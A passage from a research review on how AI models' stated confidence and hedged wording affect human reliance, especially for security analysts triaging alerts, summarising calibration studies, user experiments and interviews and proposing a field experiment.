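| The same, with hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
| The original message and the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

With the original messages, which often just repeated the person's own vague instruction, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. About half of the improvement to 36% came from the descriptions alone. The descriptions didn't make the AI sound less confident, but they let people compare the piece it had placed with the one they had asked for. The other half came from the researchers' hedges. People who saw both the descriptions and the hedges told right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board.

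The two hedged groups read the same hedging phrases, so the difference between them came from where the hedges were placed. For one group, the researchers used their knowledge of which moves were wrong, hedging about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they imitated what a product could do. They separately asked GPT-4.1 for the probability of each of the 24 pieces and added a hedge when the probabilities were spread widely enough. They set the threshold so that hedges would be about as common as errors.

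Of the hedges placed this way, 29 fell on wrong moves and 13 on right ones, so 69% were on errors. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done almost as well. On the turns used in the experiment, the model's probabilities had an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

The hedges still made people less likely to accept a move. Compared with the group that saw only descriptions, people accepted 41% instead of 57% of the wrong moves that the model hedged, and 49% instead of 87% of the right ones. They accepted slightly more of the errors that it failed to hedge, 62% instead of 56%. Overall, people were estimated to be worse at telling right moves from wrong ones with the model-placed hedges than with descriptions alone, but the difference was not significant.

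Poelitz and colleagues describe the researcher-placed hedges as an experimental device, since a tool that knew which of its answers were wrong would not give those answers, so the result is an upper limit. Participants also judged recordings, and nothing depended on their choices. Neither this experiment nor the one with logic puzzles varied both the form of the signal and its targeting, so they show that targeting matters a great deal but not how its effect compares with that of form.

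### Do models' numbers track correctness?

How closely a real tool can match the researchers' hedges depends on how well the model's own signals identify its errors. Poelitz and colleagues measured this on a larger set of GPT-4.1's moves, of which 53% were right. The probabilities of the tokens naming the chosen piece averaged 0.97, which was far too high, and their AUC, which measures how well they separated right moves from wrong ones, was 0.64. Two adjustments fixed the calibration but barely changed the AUC. Rescaling the probabilities gave an average of 0.53 and an AUC of 0.62, and asking the model for its probabilities in a separate request gave an average of 0.55 and an AUC of 0.65.

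They also tested what makes the signal fail, using GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When the instructions became vaguer, the models' uncertainty rose as their accuracy fell. When the researchers instead added pieces that looked like the right one, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points at each step, but uncertainty barely changed. Often the models gave a look-alike the highest probability and were nearly as sure of it as they had been of the right piece. In triage, a backup and a data theft can both appear as a large transfer to a new address. If triage tools behave the same way, their confidence will be least helpful on these alerts.

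Some newer models state very high confidence on nearly everything. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports on question answering by models from six companies. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more on 118 of 123 answers. Its confidence on those 118 averaged 98, and 81% were right. Going by the reported figures, it gave 26 wrong answers, and a user who checked every answer below 90 would find four of them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in one condition and mildly overconfident in the other, and it spread its answers over more levels of confidence.

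*ConfidenceBench* (2026), which scores the probabilities models state on multiple-choice questions, also found large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score (0.103) and clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, though it was underconfident on every type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score (0.367). Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated. The benchmark uses a small, private set of exam-style questions, so a security team would still have to test its own tool.

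### What a stated confidence measures

A model's stated confidence, such as "85%", may reflect something other than the chance that its answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models a question and then how confident they were in the answer. The model later chose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". If stated confidence were an estimate of correctness, it should predict this choice only about as well as it predicts whether the answer is right.

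The signal predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUC 0.16 higher on average across eight model set-ups. In the four set-ups that answered without written reasoning, numerical confidence had an AUC for correctness of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for adjusted token probabilities. Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one test.

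The gap could arise simply because the model commits to an answer whenever its confidence passes a threshold. Its confidence would then predict the choice very well even if it measured only the evidence for the answer. Kumaran tested this by removing from stated confidence whatever the token probabilities could explain. In the models without written reasoning, what remained of a confidence rating in words still predicted the choice (median AUC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). Part of the rating therefore seems to reflect the model's readiness to commit to its answer.

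This check assumes that token probabilities are the best available measure of the evidence. That assumption is less safe for models that reason in writing, whose stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. Commitment is also somewhat related to accuracy, since every model declined to answer more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

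The finding matters for tools that both act on an alert and report their confidence. If an agent closes an alert and shows "95%", that figure may partly restate the agent's willingness to close it. An analyst who treats the closure and the score as separate evidence would then be counting some of the same evidence twice.

### Do models' words track correctness?

Words might mark wrong recommendations better than figures if models expressed doubt more accurately in words. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found this difference in one small model, Qwen3-4B. They gave it 300 short stories that left the answer open, such as one about a pencil that could be in either of two boxes. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence with a word such as "is" or "might", in 27% when it could reply "I don't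 know", and in 80% when it scored its confidence from 1 to 5.

The 80% is probably inflated. The prompt for the score did not ask the model to answer the question first, so a 5 could mean that it was sure what the story did and didn't establish. But the researchers also found 20 components of the model's internal activity that drove expressions of doubt. Amplifying these corrected 32 of the 34 overconfident sentences and 30 of the 82 failures to say "I don't know", but only 1 of the 241 overconfident scores. In this model, information about doubt affected the wording but mostly not the score. This complicates the view that form matters less than targeting, because the form a developer asks for can affect how well the signal is targeted.

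Larger models do not use hedging phrases to mark fine differences in confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences where it used that phrase. They measured internal confidence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict the sentence. This tests whether a phrase reflects the model's consistency, not its accuracy.

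Each phrase kept a fairly stable meaning within one set of questions, but the meaning shifted on a different set, and the typical error in predicting confidence from the phrase rose from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5. The phrases also differed little from each other in meaning. Most models ranked them in a similar order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A triage tool told to use seven official likelihood terms might therefore convey little more than whether a statement is hedged.

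Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, fitted to each phrase, such as "very likely", the probability that best explained which of a model's answers were right. They then compared that probability with how people read the phrase. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o on science questions.

| Phrase | Fitted probability for GPT-4o | Typical human reading |
|---|---|---|
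| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o's "I think" was a better sign of a right answer than its "very likely", the reverse of how people read them. On a set of school mathematics problems, taking the phrases at their human meaning gave an AUC of 0.41, worse than chance, and using values fitted to the model's own answers raised it to about 0.6. A developer can therefore recover some information by estimating how often a model is right when it uses each phrase, then showing users a phrase that matches. But the fitted values are specific to the model and the task, and some are implausible. "Likely" came out at 0, perhaps because few answers used it.

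The evidence on words comes from older models than the evidence on numbers. The newest models Duan and colleagues tested were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, and Liu and Cohan tested no version of Claude. Kumaran's newest models were Gemma 4 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. None of these papers covers the newest flagship models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Opus 4.6 separated its right and wrong answers fairly well on some tasks, so the weak results for other models may not carry over to the newest ones.

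### What a misplaced signal costs

An inaccurate confidence figure is most dangerous when someone uses it in a calculation. Suppose a needless check counts as a loss of 1 and a missed attack as a loss of 50, and a tool closes alerts with an average stated confidence of 98.5%. Closing an alert then seems better than checking it, with an expected loss of 0.015 × 50 = 0.75 against 0.985. If the tool's verdicts were in fact right 83% of the time, as GPT-5.6 Sol's most confident answers were in the other condition of that test, the expected loss would be 0.17 × 50 = 8.5 for closing and 0.83 for checking. Choosing the smaller expected loss is a sound rule, but using the stated confidence here leads to the choice with about ten times the expected loss.

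A misplaced hedge does its harm by making people reject good recommendations. Let $\pi$ be the share of hedges that fall on wrong recommendations, $d_w$ the drop in acceptance that a hedge causes on a wrong one, and $d_r$ the drop on a right one. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, hedges help when

$$\pi > \frac{d_r}{d_r + d_w}$$

In the experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, the hedges the model placed lowered acceptance by 16 percentage points on wrong moves and 38 on right ones. For a net gain, at least 70% of the hedges therefore had to fall on wrong moves. The actual share was 69%, which fits the lack of any gain, though the estimates of the two drops are rough.

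The break-even point is lower when missing an error is worse than an unnecessary check. If it is $k$ times as bad, hedges help when

$$\pi > \frac{d_r}{d_r + k\,d_w}$$

With $k$ = 50 and the same drops, less than 5% of the hedges would have to fall on errors for them to be worth showing. Even crude hedges would then be worthwhile for a tool that is often wrong, but they could still do harm for a tool that is rarely wrong. If only 2% of a tool's "false positive" verdicts are wrong, about 2% of randomly placed hedges would fall on errors, and that share would have to slightly more than double for the hedges to be worth showing.

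## Whether the findings hold for security analysts

Many of the experiments described so far used an AI that was often wrong, sometimes on half the questions, and gave each participant only a few cases to judge. A security analyst may work through hundreds of alerts in a day with a tool that is rarely wrong, and may never learn which of its verdicts were mistakes. Confidence cues could influence analysts either more or less than they influenced the participants in these short experiments.

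### The conditions of triage

Real attacks usually make up a small share of alerts, so a tool's "true positive" and "false positive" verdicts have very different error rates. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 alerts are attacks, and a tool flags 90 of them and correctly clears 95% of the harmless alerts. It will label 585 alerts "true positive", of which 495 (85%) are harmless, and 9,415 alerts "false positive", of which ten are attacks. An analyst who checked every "false positive" verdict would find about one mistake per 940 checks. From experience, the analyst would have good reason to doubt the tool's alarms and almost no reason to check the alerts it clears, although those include the missed attacks.

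Analysts also work under time pressure. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in SOCs at 17 organisations. Seven were analysts, and the rest were engineers, managers and staff who simulate attacks. Asked to rate five risks of using language models, interviewees rated over-reliance highest in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could let a real attack through. Most blamed human factors, such as habit, time pressure and fatigue, more than the technology. One SOC manager expected people to skip a review because the tool had been working well, "and then they skip it again and again". A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check a model's output. The interviewees were volunteers with experience of language models, and the researchers had put over-reliance on the list, so the interviews are better evidence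 of what practitioners fear than of how often over-reliance happens.

Security analysts get feedback late or not at all, and people seem to need to know the right answers to judge an adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that an AI assistant that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time when they never learned the right answers.

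### A simulated SOC with implicit cues

Malamas and Koutras tried to reproduce some of these conditions. Each participant spent one session triaging a stream of alerts, some clearly harmless, some clearly malicious and some ambiguous or misleading. An AI tool recommended a priority and a severity for each alert, with a short explanation and cues about its confidence, and some of its recommendations were wrong. The researchers logged decisions, response times and every time a participant departed from the tool's advice. They also asked participants to explain their reasoning at intervals and held a short debriefing at the end.

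Participants accepted assertively worded recommendations more often than hedged ones, even if they had earlier expressed doubts about the tool, and some cited its tone as a reason. They were also more likely to follow recommendations that were visually prominent or consistent with the tool's earlier output, even on borderline alerts, though they rarely mentioned these features. When most recommendations in a stretch of alerts sounded confident, participants began accepting them automatically sooner. They kept deliberating for longer when confident and cautious recommendations were mixed.

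As the session went on, most participants settled into a habit of either relying on the tool or doubting it. Some accepted more and more recommendations, spent less time on each and described their later decisions as "obvious". Others, who had seen a misleading recommendation early, kept checking and overriding the tool even after it began handling alerts correctly. The cues reinforced both habits. People inclined to rely on the tool responded most to confident framing, while sceptics took cautious wording as confirmation that they were right to doubt it.

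The evidence behind these findings is thin. Malamas and Koutras give no number of participants and no statistical tests, so a reader can't tell whether the effects were large or could have arisen by chance. Not all participants were SOC analysts. No participant saw a stated probability, so the study can't show whether a number would have changed reliance more than the cues did. The researchers also don't describe varying the cues one at a time, so it's unclear whether the wording, prominence or repetition mattered most.

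The comparison between people who did and did not meet early errors has another problem. All participants saw the same alerts and system behaviour in the same order, so everyone received the same misleading recommendations at the same points. The groups can have differed only in whether people noticed the mistakes or how they reacted to them. Someone who catches an early mistake is probably more careful or skilled than someone who misses it, and would probably override the tool more often later anyway.

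Using a single sequence also makes the other results hard to interpret. If every participant saw the same wording on a given alert, the assertive wording may have appeared on the clearer alerts. Malamas and Koutras report that the cues mattered even when alert quality was unchanged, but do not explain how they kept it the same. Participants might also have decided faster towards the end because they had practised.

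The paper does not report how many of the overrides were correct. An analyst who keeps checking a tool that has already misled them may be doing the job well. Malamas and Koutras accept that both habits can be rational responses to uncertainty and workload.

The finding about assertive wording is the most credible, because Zhou and colleagues and Kim and colleagues found similar results in controlled experiments with lay people. The finding about runs of confident verdicts has no comparable support, although practitioners describe worrying runs. One manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. The manager knew about the backups, but an analyst who didn't might have taken the repeated verdict as confirmation.

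### How long early errors matter

Better-controlled experiments disagree about the effect of early mistakes. In a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who first saw an AI perform well came to rely on it too much and made more mistakes, while people who first saw it make errors underestimated it. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues doubted that this would hold when people can correct the AI's output, as they often can in practice (*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, 2025).

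In one experiment, 359 people saw 40 blurred photographs, each with a box that an AI had supposedly drawn around a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Overall, the AI was right on 60% of the photographs for every group. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the rest. All the groups saw the same photographs, so any difference between the rising and falling groups came from the order.

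The order had a small effect on how closely people agreed with the AI, and none on how accurate or trustworthy they thought it was. In a second experiment, people completed two sessions and all believed that the developers had updated the AI in between. This time, the order had no effect on agreement. Because every participant believed in the update, the experiment can't show that the belief made the difference. It therefore doesn't establish that announcing a major update would lead analysts in a SOC to judge the new version afresh.

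The task also differs from triage in how easily people can check the AI's answers, which probably matters. Participants could see in the photograph whether the box was in the right place, so they had little need to rely on the AI's record. An analyst often can't see whether someone approved a data transfer, and may rely on an impression of the tool instead. Participants in the trivia experiment by Zhou and colleagues couldn't judge the answers for themselves either, and they made poorer choices after the AI made a few confident errors early on. Early errors may therefore do the most lasting damage where users can't check the tool's work, but none of these experiments varied how easy checking was.

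### Explanation styles tested with analysts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI recommendation to 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. They saw four alerts with each explanation style, and the order of the styles varied between participants. Two senior SOC analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand.

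The confidence display used probability bars, shading that varied with confidence, and colours for alert severity. The written rationale gave the tool's reasons in two or three sentences. The counterfactual described what would have changed the recommendation, for example that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. The hybrid showed a confidence bar with a rationale that participants could open beneath it.

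| Style | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Self-rated trust (0–100) | Changed their first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Confidence bar with rationale | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

Participants were significantly more accurate with the counterfactual or the hybrid than with the confidence display or the written rationale. The counterfactual and the hybrid did not differ significantly, and Rajhans reports no significant difference between the other two. Each percentage is based on only 96 decisions, so the 17-point gap between the confidence display and the hybrid amounts to about 16 decisions.

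Rajhans did not test a bare verdict, so the confidence display may have helped, harmed or made no difference. The display also mixed a stated probability with an implicit cue (the shading) and with severity, so the results do not establish that a probability is the weakest aid. Rajhans does not report how often the AI was right, so readers cannot tell whether the errors came from accepting wrong recommendations or from rejecting right ones.

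Rajhans's "trust calibration" scores come from a questionnaire about trust in automation, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, so a higher score means more trust, whether or not the tool was reliable. Rajhans also describes the 23% of judgements that changed with the hybrid as "justified", but the measure counted every change, including any from right to wrong. Rajhans calls the paper's design advice preliminary because of the small sample. Rajhans is a software engineering manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

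The comparison of the written rationale with the hybrid is the most relevant to current products such as Google's and CrowdStrike's. Accuracy was 11 points higher with the hybrid, but participants chose when to open the rationale in the hybrid, and that control may explain part of the gain. Counterfactuals took 4.5 seconds longer per alert than rationales, which adds up to half an hour over 400 alerts.

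A larger experiment gives less reason to expect explanations to help. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) studied 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge who worked with an AI on blocking malicious internet domains. People who saw explanations of the AI's decisions trusted it less afterwards and performed no better, though they did not find the task more demanding. Participants' comments suggested that they applied their own criteria, and that seeing where the AI drew its boundaries may have added ambiguity. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, however, an explanation led lay people to follow the AI more often. The first study measured trust and the second measured agreement, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that security specialists will respond to explanations as lay people do.

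Specialists can still be swayed by reasons that look sound. *Too Much to Trust?* (2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 analysts, and found them willing to accept less accurate outputs when the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. An engineer interviewed by Thurner and colleagues similarly observed that language models can produce sound reasoning even when they are wrong.

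### Scores that analysts must defend

Participants in an experiment rarely have to explain a decision to a customer or an auditor months later. Raghvendra Singh, a doctoral researcher, interviewed 32 security professionals in industries such as finance, health care and technology, according to the University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*. They cared whether an AI output was right and whether they could defend acting on it to regulators, lawyers or internal auditors. An AI program wrote the university's article and staff edited it, so the published abstract is a safer source where the two overlap. The abstract of Singh and Mulgund's *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* (2025) reports 12 interviews, and the 32 may include later ones.

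Singh and Mulgund found that AI tools moved the analysts' effort instead of removing it. Analysts spent less attention on raw events and more on reading and verifying confidence scores, explanations and records of where the evidence came from, which they call "explanation load". A percentage that takes a second to read may therefore take much longer to use if the analyst must first check where it came from.

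When a person and the AI disagreed, organisations used second opinions, dual approval, escalation and written records of the override. These procedures can catch hasty decisions, but they also make disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing. If documenting an override takes five minutes and accepting a verdict takes no time, an analyst with ten doubtful verdicts at the end of a shift can save 50 minutes by accepting them all.

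A stated probability could affect this choice in a way that an implicit cue might not, because the number can stay in the log. After a breach, an auditor could ask why the analyst closed an alert when the tool gave its "false positive" verdict only 60% confidence. The log may not show that the verdict appeared in pale type. The log could also protect an analyst who followed a 97% verdict that turned out to be wrong. A number might therefore change reliance more in a SOC than in a laboratory, even among analysts who don't use it to judge the alert. This is a conjecture, since the interviews did not compare analysts who saw numbers with those who didn't.

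Accountability may also weaken when analysts use AI to reach a verdict. People told Thurner and colleagues that analysts then feel less personally responsible for it. One security chief asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor would be to blame for a model's mistake. If an organisation has not settled that question, analysts may see less need to check a confident AI verdict.

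The interviews also give reason to doubt that early experience fixes trust for good. According to the University at Buffalo, confidence in AI tools repeatedly rose after visible successes and fell after errors or well-publicised failures. Malamas and Koutras observed single sessions, in which habits had little time to change. Both accounts could be accurate if trust is stable within a shift but changes between shifts, as news of a success or failure spreads through the team. If so, an hour-long experiment would miss much of the change.

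### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested stated probabilities against implicit cues with working analysts over a long run of alerts. Chowdhury and Tanvir, whose own comparison used simulated analysts, note in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* that researchers have scarcely studied how trust signals change triage decisions. One reason is that analysts are hard to recruit, which Ronal Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) cited in *ContextBuddy* when they trained software agents to stand in for analysts. They then tested their assistant on 13 non-experts. Microsoft tested its Security Copilot on 149 novices. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 survey, warns that Microsoft was evaluating its own product and that nobody has independently replicated the trial.

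Researchers can get access to working analysts, however. Thurner and colleagues describe a field study of 45 analysts in one SOC, who sent 3,090 queries to a language model over ten months, or about seven a month each. They mostly used it to make sense of technical material and rarely to settle a verdict. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant built for a working SOC by researchers who observed its use while working there as analysts. Researchers could run an experiment under a similar arrangement.

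Thurner and colleagues propose that researchers compare senior and junior analysts under time pressure, with and without a language model, and vary the model's reasoning, sources and confidence indicators. To find out whether numbers outweigh implicit cues, the experiment would also have to show each kind of wording both with and without a number. For example, if the tool has 60% confidence that a large data transfer is a backup, its message could sound certain or tentative and could include or omit the 60% figure, which makes four versions.

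| | Assertive wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| **No number** | "This is a routine backup." | "This may be a routine backup." |
| **Number** | "This is a routine backup. Confidence: 60%." | "This may be a routine backup. Confidence: 60%." |

In an experiment, half the analysts would see a probability with every verdict, and the wording would vary at random from alert to alert. Suppose the analysts without probabilities accept 80% of the assertive verdicts and 60% of the hedged ones, while those with probabilities accept 72% and 68%. The probabilities would then have cut the effect of the wording from 20 percentage points to four. The tool's confidence would also vary, independently of the wording, so researchers could check whether, among analysts who see probabilities, a rise in confidence from 60% to 95% changed acceptance more than a switch from hedged to assertive wording.

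The experiment is difficult because the tool's errors are rare. If the tool wrongly cleared one alert in 940, an analyst who handled 400 alerts a day for ten days would see about four of these errors, too few to measure the effect of wording. The researchers could add artificial attack alerts to the queue and have the tool label them harmless. If these made up 1% of the alerts, each analyst would see 40. With 40 analysts who accepted about half of these verdicts, the experiment could reliably detect a drop of about 14 points in the effect of wording. That would be enough to detect the 16-point drop in the example, but not a much smaller one.

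Artificial alerts would not put real systems at risk, but they would take up analysts' time. They would also make errors more common than usual, and analysts who knew about them might check more. The researchers would therefore have to keep the artificial alerts rare and compare how much analysts checked before and during the experiment.

Researchers could use the same set-up to test the claim about early errors by randomly assigning analysts to see most of the wrong verdicts in either the first days or the last. Malamas and Koutras could not make this comparison because they gave everyone the same sequence. Researchers could also tell a random half of the analysts, at the end of each shift, which artificial attacks they had missed. Because the experiment would run in a live SOC, analysts would still have to document their overrides and answer for their decisions, pressures that laboratory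 studies leave out.
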